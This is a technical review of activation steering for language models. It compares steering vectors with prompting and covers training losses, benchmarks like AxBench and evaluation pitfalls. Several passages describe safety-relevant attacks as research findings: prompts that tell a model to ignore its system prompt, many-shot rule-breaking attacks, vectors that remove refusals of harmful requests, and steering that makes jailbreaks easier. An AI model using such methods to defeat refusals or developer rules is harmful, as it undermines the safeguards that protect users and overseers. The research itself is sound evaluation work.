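Later results suggest that tuning matters more than model size here. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both losses on Qwen 2.5 32B, and RePS scored 0.947 against 0.798. A better procedure for setting the steering strength raised the scores to 0.982 and 0.919, reducing the lead from 0.149 to 0.063. RePS's advantage may therefore come partly from compensating for badly chosen strengths.

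RePS can also train larger edits than a single vector. On Gemma 2 2B at layer 10, low-rank adapters scored 0.798, slightly above the vector's 0.756. But on Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 1.269, compared with 0.982 for adapters and 0.436 for a form of representation fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues think a longer search for settings might improve the larger edits.

### Why BiPO does badly on AxBench

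BiPO scored lower than the difference in means on AxBench, although it had clearly beaten averaged vectors on Llama 2. The low score is probably not a fluke, because *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports results for a BiPO-based method on Gemma 2 9B that are consistent with Wu and colleagues' AxBench results.

Wu and colleagues blame the comparison with the original model. This explanation fits the difference between the tasks. Expressing an interest in power is a plausible reply to a question about becoming President, so the vector has to change the probabilities much less than it would to get apple trees into an answer about sorting a list.

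Wu and colleagues also cite work that found BiPO less effective on the large models that companies deploy. But BiPO did just as badly on Gemma 2 2B, which is much smaller than the Llama 2 model in the original experiments, so model size doesn't explain these scores.

The steering strength during training may be at least as important. Wu and colleagues trained the RePS and language-modelling vectors with sampled strengths, but they describe BiPO's strengths as drawn from between −1 and 1. Bao and colleagues list AxBench scores of 0.072 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.024 on Gemma 2 9B for vectors trained with the language-modelling loss at a fixed strength of 1. With sampled strengths, the scores were 0.663 and 0.788. So the language-modelling loss, which makes no comparison with the original model, did worse than BiPO when the training strength was small.

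Small strengths could cause this because the added vector may be too short relative to the activation. An activation of 2,000 numbers with a typical size of 1 has a length of about 45, so adding a vector of length 1 barely changes it. Training can lengthen the vector, but only in small steps, and it may end before the vector is long enough.

AxBench's scoring also gives weak vectors low scores. The final score is a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever one of its parts is zero, so an answer without the concept scores zero even if it is otherwise perfect. In Cao and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a small change in tone could raise the rating.

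Researchers could separate these explanations by training BiPO with the same strengths as RePS. If BiPO's score rose close to that of the language-modelling loss, the comparison with the original model would not be the main problem.

### Training the strength along with the vector

Most researchers choose the final strength after training, by generating answers at many strengths and scoring them. Bao and colleagues avoid this search by training the strength α together with the direction v. The model adds the product αv, so the effect of a step in either one grows with the size of the other. They find that as a model's activations get wider, the learning rates for α and v should be inversely proportional to each other, and the starting strength should grow with the square root of the width. Users still have to tune a few settings for each model and layer, but can then reuse them for every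 concept.

PrOSV adds the steering vector only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the vector affects the answer only through attention. Steering four tokens, two at each end, worked best overall. With a preference loss, PrOSV scored 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.102 on Qwen 2.5 32B, where it beat prompting (1.060).

The larger benefit is to the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues steered models towards 50 unrelated concepts while the models solved a short version of GSM8K. The percentages of correct answers were:

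| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Preference-trained vector, prompt tokens only | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Preference-trained vector, every token | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Adding a vector at every token, as is usual, almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, whereas MMLU scores in the BiPO experiments were unchanged. Having to mention an irrelevant concept can't explain this damage, because prompting for the same concepts lowered scores by only about 4 points. MMLU needs only one letter per question, while a maths solution has many steps that the vector can disturb. Concept vectors may also have to be much stronger than persona vectors.

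However, when the user asked the model to avoid the concept, vectors added at every token were the hardest to override, and prompting was the easiest.

### Suppressing a concept

Wu and colleagues also tested whether their vectors could keep a concept out of answers. They rewrote instructions to encourage the concept, then either told the model to avoid it or applied the vector with a negative strength. This differs from training, where RePS removes a component of the activation and never subtracts the vector. The scores reward the absence of the concept:

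| Method | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Language-modelling loss | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting worked best on every model, and RePS outperformed the language-modelling loss only on the larger ones. This is a small gain for a loss with a separate term for suppression. In the example with log-probabilities of −40 and −100, the suppression term starts at 0.26 and the other term at about 119, so the suppression term has little influence on the vector.

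Vectors did better than system prompts when users tried to make the model break the rules. For 20 simple rules, Wu and colleagues wrote prompts that told the model to ignore its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. On Gemma 3 12B, the RePS vector scored 0.870, compared with 0.427 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.171 for one placed after it. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135. Larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to ignore earlier ones.

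A second attack filled the prompt with many example answers that broke the rule. Against this attack, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message, and much better than one placed before it. However, the model sometimes reveals the system prompt's contents when the prompt is placed after the message.

These comparisons are somewhat biased towards the vector, because the first attack tells the model to disregard a system prompt, and with a vector the rule isn't in the prompt. Prompts optimised against the steered model would be a harder test.

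### Does DPO itself add one direction?

BiPO replaces DPO's changes to the weights with a single vector. Raina and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that ordinary DPO already does something close to this, and *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) sets out their argument.

A language model has an output vector e for each possible next token. The token's log-probability is the dot product of e with the final activation h, minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. When we compare two candidates for the same position, the normalising term cancels:

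log p(wanted token) − log p(unwanted token) = h · (e_wanted − e_unwanted)

If the output vectors of the wanted and unwanted tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and h is (2, 1), the difference is 1, so the wanted token is about 2.7 times as probable as the unwanted one. Moving h along (1, −1) increases the difference fastest. Adding half of that vector gives (2.5, 0.5), which makes the wanted token about 7.4 times as probable as the unwanted one.

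The result so far is exact, but the direction depends on the pair of tokens. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the direction is e_A − e_B if A is the wanted answer and e_B − e_A if B is. These directions cancel in a balanced set of questions. To claim that DPO moves all activations in one shared direction, Raina and colleagues must also approximate the effect of training as linear and the direction as the same for every example. Jafari and colleagues point out that the formula alone doesn't imply a shared direction.

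For long answers, the formula is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that point, the model is processing two different texts, so it has two different activations, h and h′. The difference in log-probability for the next token is then

h · e_wanted − h′ · e_unwanted − (log Z − log Z′)

where Z and Z′ come from the two normalising terms. They no longer cancel, and no single vector determines the difference. If two 200-token answers differ from the first word, the exact formula covers only one position out of 200.

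The claim is most plausible for behaviours that depend heavily on an early word, such as whether an answer opens with an apology or with "Sure", and least plausible for general preferences, where what makes an answer better varies between prompts. On UltraFeedback, adding a fixed averaged vector left the preference loss far above that of a fully fine-tuned model. A direct test would compare a model's activations before and after DPO on many prompts and measure how much of the change lies along one direction. The formula describes the final layer, so even a clear result there would not show that adding a vector at layer 15 has the same effect as DPO.

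### Training in a sparse space

A vector in the ordinary activation space may affect several concepts at once because of superposition. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the vector in the space of a sparse autoencoder. It adds the vector to an activation's feature values, sets negative values to zero and converts the result back into an activation. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

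Suppose the feature values are (0, 3, 0.5) and the vector is (1, 0, −2). Adding the vector gives (1, 3, −1.5), which becomes (1, 3, 0) after negative values are set to zero. Subtracting it gives (−1, 3, 2.5), which becomes (0, 3, 2.5). Adding and subtracting are therefore not exact opposites, unlike in BiPO. The loss otherwise has the same form as BiPO's, including the division by the unsteered model's probabilities, although the paper calls the method reference-free.

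YaPO learned much faster. Its loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. A lower preference loss does not guarantee better answers, so the tests on new questions are more informative. Bounhar and colleagues wrote questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language, such as Morocco and Egypt, and steered Gemma 2 2B towards each country's answers. In one version, the user names their country, and in the other the model has to infer it from dialect and context. For three Portuguese-speaking countries, the average percentages of correct multiple-choice answers were:

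| Method | Country named | Country not named |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| BiPO | 31.2 | 27.7 |
| Average in the sparse space | 39.0 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary difference in means | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| YaPO | 44.0 | 38.2 |

YaPO beats averaging in the ordinary space by only 1 to 3 points, mostly because of Portugal. When the user named the country, averaging did better for Brazil in the ordinary space and for Mozambique in the sparse space. BiPO again did much worse than averaging on a Gemma model. The unsteered model could already give the answers in this test, so out-of-place concepts can't explain the result, which adds to the suspicion that BiPO's training settings don't suit these models.

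The paper also reports that YaPO works for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, made-up facts and jailbreaks, with no measurable loss on MMLU. YaPO requires a model with a trained sparse autoencoder, which is one reason the researchers chose Gemma 2.

### Edits that depend on the input

BiPO, RePS and YaPO each need a new vector for every concept. In MetaSteer, Jafari and colleagues instead train one set of adapters for all concepts, using the ordinary DPO loss. They place the adapters on the attention matrices that produce the queries, keys, values and output.

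An adapter's effect varies with the text even though its weights are fixed. The simplest adapter has two vectors, a and b, and adds (z · a) × b to a query, where z is the current activation. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the activation (3, 1) produces a change of (0, 6), while (0, 5) produces none. Changes to the queries and keys alter which tokens the model attends to, so the overall effect is not limited to one direction.

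The researchers trained MetaSteer on pairs from many concepts, then tested it on concepts not in the training data. On AxBench, MetaSteer scored 1.52 with Gemma 2 9B, where prompting scored 1.24, and 1.59 with Qwen3 4B, where prompting scored 1.53. On Gemma, MetaSteer's answers included the concept more often and were more fluent than those from prompting, but they scored lower for following the instruction (1.58 compared with 1.80). Prompting scored only 1.075 on the same model in Wu and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, and it is unclear how far MetaSteer is ahead of RePS.

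The adapters can target a particular concept only if it is part of the input, so MetaSteer may work largely by making the model follow a request for a concept more strongly. It is useful for steering towards thousands of concepts, but it doesn't supply a separate vector that a researcher could inspect for each one.

Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average change to the activations with the difference in means for 150 concepts. The two pointed in more similar directions for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes to how an answer develops its argument. This suggests that a fixed vector can handle broad changes better, though a different fixed vector might still work where the similarity is low.

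The researchers also tested whether agents in games about dividing money changed their behaviour as people do when angry, afraid or happy. MetaSteer matched the human pattern better than an earlier prompting method on five of six models. In a safety test, it weakened refusals in some cases when they presented a harmful request as a harmless instruction plus a risky concept.

### Steering as a dose in a human trial

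Experimenters can use a trained vector that works in both directions to strengthen or weaken a model's behaviour by degrees. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used one to study what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its users. They trained a vector for relationship-seeking on Llama 3.1 70B and made five versions of the model, with vector strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and personal). They chose a vector over a prompt because they could vary its strength smoothly and participants couldn't cancel its effect by giving the model other instructions.

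In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the five versions. Relationship-seeking rose linearly with steering strength, and the text stayed coherent. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version each for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Some participants discussed personal matters and others UK policy.

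On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The engagement advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Relationship-seeking versions also made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

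The vector's effect on the model was linear, but the model's appeal to people and their attachment to it both peaked at moderate strengths. A trial with only a warm and a cold version would have missed this. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model behaved like their steered model at a strength of 0.28.

The vector increased humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and personal disclosures together, so the results don't show which of them matters. Developers usually collect preference judgements after short interactions, but in this trial first impressions overestimated how much people would enjoy a relationship-seeking model after a month. A vector trained on such judgements could push a model towards behaviour that its users like less over time.

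## Measuring whether steering worked

Suppose a researcher adds a vector meant to make a model's answers more formal, and they become more formal. The researcher still needs to check separately whether the vector works on prompts unlike those used to compute it, whether any disturbance of the same size would have had a similar effect, and whether a one-line instruction would have done better.

### A test procedure

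A thorough test has six parts:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets. Compute the vector with the first, choose its layer and strength with the second, and report results on the third. This rules out a vector that works only on familiar prompts and a strength that did well by luck.
2. Use both multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing, in case the vector only changes which option the model picks.
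3. Repeat the test with a random vector of the same length. If the effect is the same, it has nothing to do with the concept.
4. Ask for the behaviour in a prompt, without steering. If the prompt does as well, the vector works but may not be worth the trouble.
5. Try a range of strengths for every method. Otherwise the ranking may only reflect which method the researcher tuned best.
6. At each strength, measure fluency and unrelated abilities. A damaged model can look like a success, since a model that writes gibberish gives no harmful answers.

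Choosing the steering strength on the same prompts used to measure success inflates the measured success rate. Suppose ten strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the ten rates will average about 58%. On new prompts, the strength with that rate would succeed about 50% of the time.

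Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, make a random control vector by splitting the training examples into two groups at random and taking the difference between their mean activations. This control is probably harder to beat than a list of random numbers, because it points in directions in which real activations vary. But the two groups have nearly the same mean, so the vector will usually be short, and a fair test has to scale it to the length of the steering vector.

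Testing several steering strengths is more informative than testing one. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) plotted how strongly answers showed a trait against how coherent they were. For some methods, both fell once the strength passed a certain point. A researcher who tested only beyond that point would wrongly conclude that the vector was weak.

Side effects can also depend on the prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. Even a vector that passes all six checks provides only evidence from manipulation, one of the four kinds described earlier.

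### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench covers 500 concepts from Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each feature in these autoencoders has a short description, such as "terms related to apple trees". Researchers compute or train vectors from the machine-written answers described earlier.

In the test, the steered model answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. A judge model then gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

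- The concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clear.
- The instruction score is 0 if the answer is unrelated to the instruction, 1 if it is loosely related and 2 if it addresses the instruction directly.
- The fluency score is 0 for text that isn't fluent, 1 for noticeable errors and 2 for minor problems at most.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero:

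score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

One low score pulls the harmonic mean down further than an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1.0, although their ordinary average is 1.5. (The judge gives only whole numbers, so this case is an illustration. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.)

AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's scores before averaging across answers, and this order also matters. Suppose all of the answers are fluent, but half contain the concept and ignore the instruction, while the other half follow the instruction and lack the concept. Every answer scores zero, so the vector does too. Averaging first would give 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Zero is the more sensible result, because none of the answers did what the researcher wanted.

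### From the original results to the current ranking

In the original experiments, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, prompting beat every other method and fine-tuning came second. Methods based on representations did better at detecting concepts than at steering towards them. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which has entries from as late as 2026, also ranks single-vector steering methods against prompting. Its averages over two layers of each model are:

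| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.917 | – |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| RePS | 0.720 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The leaderboard labels the steering scores as win rates, but they must be averages on the scale from 0 to 2, because some are above 1. The linear probe ranks second in detection and last in steering, which makes it the clearest example yet that a direction can detect a concept well without being good for steering.

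HyperSteer trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept and the model's activations. It has results for only two of the four combinations of model and layer. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead on the same combinations is 0.014 points.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports a larger lead for a method called FLAS, which moves each activation along a path that a trained network computes from the concept and the activation. On Gemma 2 2B, FLAS scored 1.025 and prompting scored 0.731. On the 9B model, the scores were 1.185 and 1.075. For concepts that were not in its training data, FLAS's lead on the 9B model shrank to 0.022.

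The prompting baseline seems solid. Bao and colleagues wrote new steering prompts for Gemma 2 9B, averaging 93 tokens, and scored 1.079, almost the same as the original 1.075. Prompting no longer has the best score on AxBench, but most of the methods that beat it are trained networks whose edits change with the input, and simple averaged vectors still score far below prompting.

### Objections to AxBench

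The choice of concepts is open to criticism because few people want a model to mention apple trees in every answer, and a method that inserts such content well may be bad at making a model more honest. Prompting also has an advantage here, because a prompt can contain the words the judge checks for.

Taking concepts from autoencoder descriptions can also be unfair to the autoencoders, because if a feature's description is wrong, strengthening the feature produces something other than the concept. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, one method of filtering the features raised the autoencoder score on the leaderboard from 0.191 to 0.546. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) went further by using supervision to select and label features, and came close to the benchmark's score for low-rank adapters. Using supervision gives up some of the appeal of autoencoders, which can find features without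 labels, but the result suggests that the original low scores were partly due to poor feature selection.

The judge is another weak point. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. In AxBench, this could penalise one fault twice. A clumsy answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, but it scores 1.2 if the judge also lowers the instruction rating to 1 because of the wording. Rankings may be more reliable than scores. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, human annotators ranked steering methods in nearly the same order as GPT-4o did, although their absolute scores varied.

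AxBench also sets no minimum for quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested the effect of requiring the average fluency and instruction scores to both reach a threshold. A threshold of 1.0 changed little, and all 50 concepts remained. Above 1.2, scores fell quickly, especially for the methods that steered most strongly. At 1.7, no concept remained on which every method passed. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much loss of quality a user will accept.

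The answers in the standard Gemma 2 tests are short, so they may not show damage that builds up over a long text. Bao and colleagues saw arithmetic collapse in solutions with many steps when they applied steering vectors at every token.

Yang and colleagues address some of these problems with SteerScope, which adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness to AxBench's scores. They compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. No activation method, including HyperSteer and FLAS, expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without also having larger side effects overall. One method, which edits every layer and uses a trained gate to set the strength at each token, raised the concept score on the 9B model by 1.30 points but worsened the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12.

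The overall figure depends on how the researchers combined the side effects. They also applied all single-layer edits at layer 20 in both models, which is a poor choice for the smaller one. On the AxBench leaderboard, the difference-in-means method scores 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B but only 0.178 at layer 20, and RePS shows a similar drop. The result for the 9B model is therefore the stronger evidence for prompting.

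### Steering one behaviour and moving another

The side effects that matter most for safety may not appear in tests of general ability. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tracked nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. They used two measures. For each test of the behaviour they meant to change,

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

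Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. For all the other tests together,

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If four other scores change by 0.1, −0.2, 0 and 0, the entanglement is √0.0125, or about 0.11. Squaring removes the sign, so an unintended improvement counts as much as an unintended harm.

The researchers steered towards fewer refusals, fewer hallucinations (made-up or contradictory claims) and less social bias. The main effects were:

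| Aim | Effect on the target | Other behaviour that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals of harmful requests | The two projection methods closed over half of the gap in Llama and Qwen | More flattery and more attempts to prolong conversations; moral judgement up to 26% worse; explicit bias much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen |
| Reduce hallucination | Large gains in some models, none in others | Political views moved left in Gemma and right in Llama, with shifts of up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right |
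| Reduce bias | Less than 20% of the gap closed | Hallucination rates changed unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen |

Social behaviours, such as flattery and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. A researcher who checked a vector only on exam questions would therefore have missed most of the side effects.

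Two steering methods with the same target could have different side effects. In Llama, vectors from PCA and from multiple-choice pairs both improved accuracy on factual questions by roughly 50%. The PCA vector made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while the multiple-choice vector made it do so more often.

Siu and colleagues also divided effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods. For removing refusals, the two projection methods had ratios from 4.6 to 9.7 where they worked, while none of the three methods that add a vector exceeded 0.9. One of those three also used a difference in means, but computed it from multiple-choice pairs and added it at one layer, so the choice of pairs or the way of applying the vector must explain much of the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the difference in means is a better direction than PCA. A method that barely changes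 the target can also have a high ratio. For example, an effectiveness of 0.08 with an entanglement of 0.01 gives a ratio of 8.

To limit steering strength, the researchers normally discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusals and hallucinations, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt met a condition, as in CAST, gave a better trade-off for both targets. It did worse for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts, so the condition was met too often. Conditionally steering Llama against contradicting its source text still made it partly jailbroken, more biased and less moral.

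Siu and colleagues did not include a prompting baseline, so their results don't show how many of these changes are specific to steering. Some side effects come from the behaviour itself. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, inducing joy in Llama 3.1 8B made it easier to jailbreak, whether the researchers used a vector or a prompt. Inducing anger made its language more toxic but also made it better at withholding private information.

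### Personality and emotion

Two studies with some of the same researchers reached opposite conclusions about prompting and steering. The earlier one, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), compared several ways to make models express an emotion. Representative results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Open-ended text with the right emotion, % | Right emotion in a multiple-choice self-report, % | Fluency (1 to 5) |
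|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3 | 100.0 | 4.6 |
| Averaged vector at two middle layers | 74.6 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| Classifier vector at every layer | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8 | 34.0 | 4.5 |

The strongest vector beat the prompt in open-ended text, but its fluency score of 2.4 was well below the study's minimum of 4. Both formats matter because, with this vector, the model wrote emotionally but usually chose a different emotion in the self-report.

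Prompts still did best across all the personality traits taken together, but the gap was smaller. On extraversion, a vector applied to a few layers matched or beat the best prompt in two tests of the model's behaviour and writing style. In one of these tests, the prompt with examples pushed nearly every answer to the top of the scale. Changing a vector's strength also controlled intensity more smoothly than using words such as "slightly" in a prompt, which gave only partial control.

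Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, argued that earlier researchers had missed the best strengths. Blas and colleagues therefore measured strength in a unit that adapts to the size of each layer's activations:

one unit = half the distance between the average activations for the trait and for its opposite

If the two averages are 4,000 apart, one unit is 2,000, and a search that stops at a length of 10 covers only 0.5% of one unit. Blas and colleagues raised the strength step by step, with no fixed upper limit, until average fluency fell below 95% of its original level, more than 5% of the answers became clearly less fluent, or the answers stopped changing.

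One study tested five personality traits on 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model described what it would do in a given situation, and GPT-5.1 rated the trait in its answer. The final score, out of 10, combines the results of steering the trait up and down. Steering vectors beat an established personality prompt in 11 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. The vector scored 8.5 against the prompt's 7.3 on Olmo 3.1 32B, but 7.5 against 9.0 on Gemma 3 27B. Combining the two beat either method alone in 13 models. The target trait also changed steadily with steering strength, and a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in 89% of cases.

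These results are good evidence that earlier searches were too narrow, but weaker evidence that vectors are better than prompts in general. The answers had at most 64 tokens, and the researchers didn't test unrelated abilities. They also didn't compare their vectors with a prompt that includes examples, the strongest baseline in the 2025 study. The final comparison seems to reuse the situations on which the researchers tuned the layer and strength, which would favour the vectors.

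Their fluency check is also limited, because it uses a classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences, which can't measure whether a longer text makes sense. In an essay that Blas and colleagues present as an example of fluent steering, *Finding Nemo* features a rescue by "a fish who is a diver".

### How a prompt moves activations

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested how closely a fixed vector can reproduce a prompt's effect. They gave three language models the same texts under two different prompts, such as one asking about the topic and one asking about the emotion. They also ran similar tests with images on three vision-language models. For each layer, they looked for a single rule that would turn every activation under the first prompt into the matching activation under the second.

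They began with the simplest rule, adding a fixed vector, then allowed rotation and scaling, separate stretching along different axes, and an affine map, and finally used a small neural network. An affine map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector, so it can also combine different numbers within the activation. The fixed vector explained the largest share of the change, particularly in early layers, and the more complex rules mattered more in later layers.

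A steering vector can leave out something important, because adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the distances between them. Suppose the first number in an activation represents a story's topic and the second its emotion. A joyful story about work is at (4, 1), a sad one about work at (4, −1), and a joyful one about family at (−4, 1). The two work stories are 2 apart, while the two joyful stories are 8 apart. When the prompt asks about emotion, the joyful stories should be close together. Dividing the first number by 8 and multiplying the second by 4 would put the joyful stories 1 apart and the work stories 8 apart.

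To test the rules causally, the researchers replaced the activation at one layer with the one each rule predicted and let the model continue. Adding a vector changed the answers substantially, and each more complex rule brought them closer to the answers under the second prompt. The grouping of the activations nearly matched only with an affine map. The experiment used prompts containing questions about a text and edited one token at one layer, so it provides only indirect evidence about prompts used to elicit a personality or a concept. It offers a reason why trained edits that depend on the input do better on AxBench than fixed vectors.

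### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement over whether steering beats prompting comes from how the two are scored. A researcher can keep raising a vector's strength after stronger wording in a prompt has stopped having much effect, so steering often reaches the highest score for the target behaviour. Prompting does better when the score also includes other abilities. The emotion results fit this pattern, since the strongest vector beat the prompt but ruined the text. So do the results for FLAS, which beats prompting on AxBench's score but not in Yang and colleagues' wider comparison. Blas and colleagues limited only the loss of fluency, so their results don't contradict that comparison.

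The task probably matters too. As with BiPO, a vector has less to change when it shifts a model's attitude than when it inserts unrelated content such as a phone number.

Tuning explains part of the remaining difference. The two personality studies used similar averaged vectors, and the vectors outperformed the standard personality prompt after a wider search for strengths. If a prompt outperforms a vector, the search may therefore simply have been too narrow. But needing this search is a disadvantage of steering, since a prompt works without choosing a layer or a strength.

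The choice of models may also have favoured prompting. In the 2026 personality study, vectors beat the prompt on every Llama, Qwen and Olmo model but on only one of four Gemma models. AxBench's original experiments and SteerScope used only Gemma 2. Model choice can't be the whole explanation, though, because the personality study used later Gemma models and prompts also did best on Llama in the 2025 study. Running SteerScope on Llama and Qwen would show how much the choice of model matters.

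For most purposes, a prompt is the sensible first choice because it is easy to write and had fewer side effects in the broadest comparison so far. A vector is worth the extra work when a developer needs fine control over intensity or expects users to override instructions. The two also work together. Adding a vector to the personality prompt raised its score by 5.6% to 21.9% in 13 of the 14 models, though Blas and colleagues did not test whether the combination affected the models' other abilities.

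## Finding out why steering fails

A steering vector can fail for quite different reasons. The easiest to rule out are pairs that differ in something besides the concept, and a steering strength so high that the model can't write coherently. If neither is to blame, the symptom helps to narrow down the cause:

| Symptom | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect is good, but many inputs don't change or change the wrong way | The pairs don't share one direction, or the answer format matters | Measure how well the pair differences agree, and compare results for each answer letter |
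| The vector detects the concept but reduces it when added | The sign that suits detection is wrong for steering | Steer with both signs on new prompts |
| Very different vectors produce the same behaviour | The vectors differ mostly in parts that have little effect | Remove parts of each vector and steer again |
| Equally well-aimed vectors work on some inputs and not on others | The right change depends on the input | Compare the fixed vector with an edit that depends on the activation |

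### When the average hides failures

Most steering experiments report an average over many prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect on each prompt separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used 40 multiple-choice datasets covering personas, flattery, truthfulness and behaviours related to AI risk. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector on 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. They did this for the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, adding the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

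At each strength, they measured how strongly the model favoured the wanted answer:

preference = log p(wanted answer) − log p(unwanted answer)

They then fitted a straight line through the seven values and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the preference rises steadily from −3 at the lowest strength to 3 at the highest, the steerability is 2. A slope of zero means the vector does nothing, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect. If 70% of the questions have a slope of 2 and the other 30% have a slope of −1, the average is 1.1, which looks like a success even though steering backfires on almost a third of them.

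Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, and in several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. This can happen when the vector is irrelevant to the behaviour, in which case the slopes will be close to zero and about half will be negative by chance. It can also happen when the vector has strong but opposite effects on two kinds of question, in which case the slopes will form two clusters. Tan and colleagues found two clusters in some datasets, including one about short-sighted choices.

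Part of the variation between questions comes from the answer format, because the models remain biased towards particular letters and words even when the training pairs are balanced. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. A researcher can check for it by computing steerability separately for questions where the wanted answer is A and questions where it is B. If the slopes are positive in one group and negative in the other, the vector is probably changing the choice of letter more than the behaviour.

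Switching to another model may not help, because behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama were usually hard to steer in Qwen too. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Steerability also carried over fairly well when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the vectors were less effective on average with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. They tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This correlation was weak, but it is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

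### Predicting reliability from the pairs

A researcher can get some warning of these failures before steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the Llama model on 36 behaviours. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and on 3% to 50% of the questions for individual behaviours. Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

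One is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average of all the differences. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), and each has a similarity of only 0.32 with that average. When the confound shrinks from 3 to 0.5, the similarity rises to 0.89 but the average stays the same, so the problem can be detected only by looking at the individual differences.

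The other measurement is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector:

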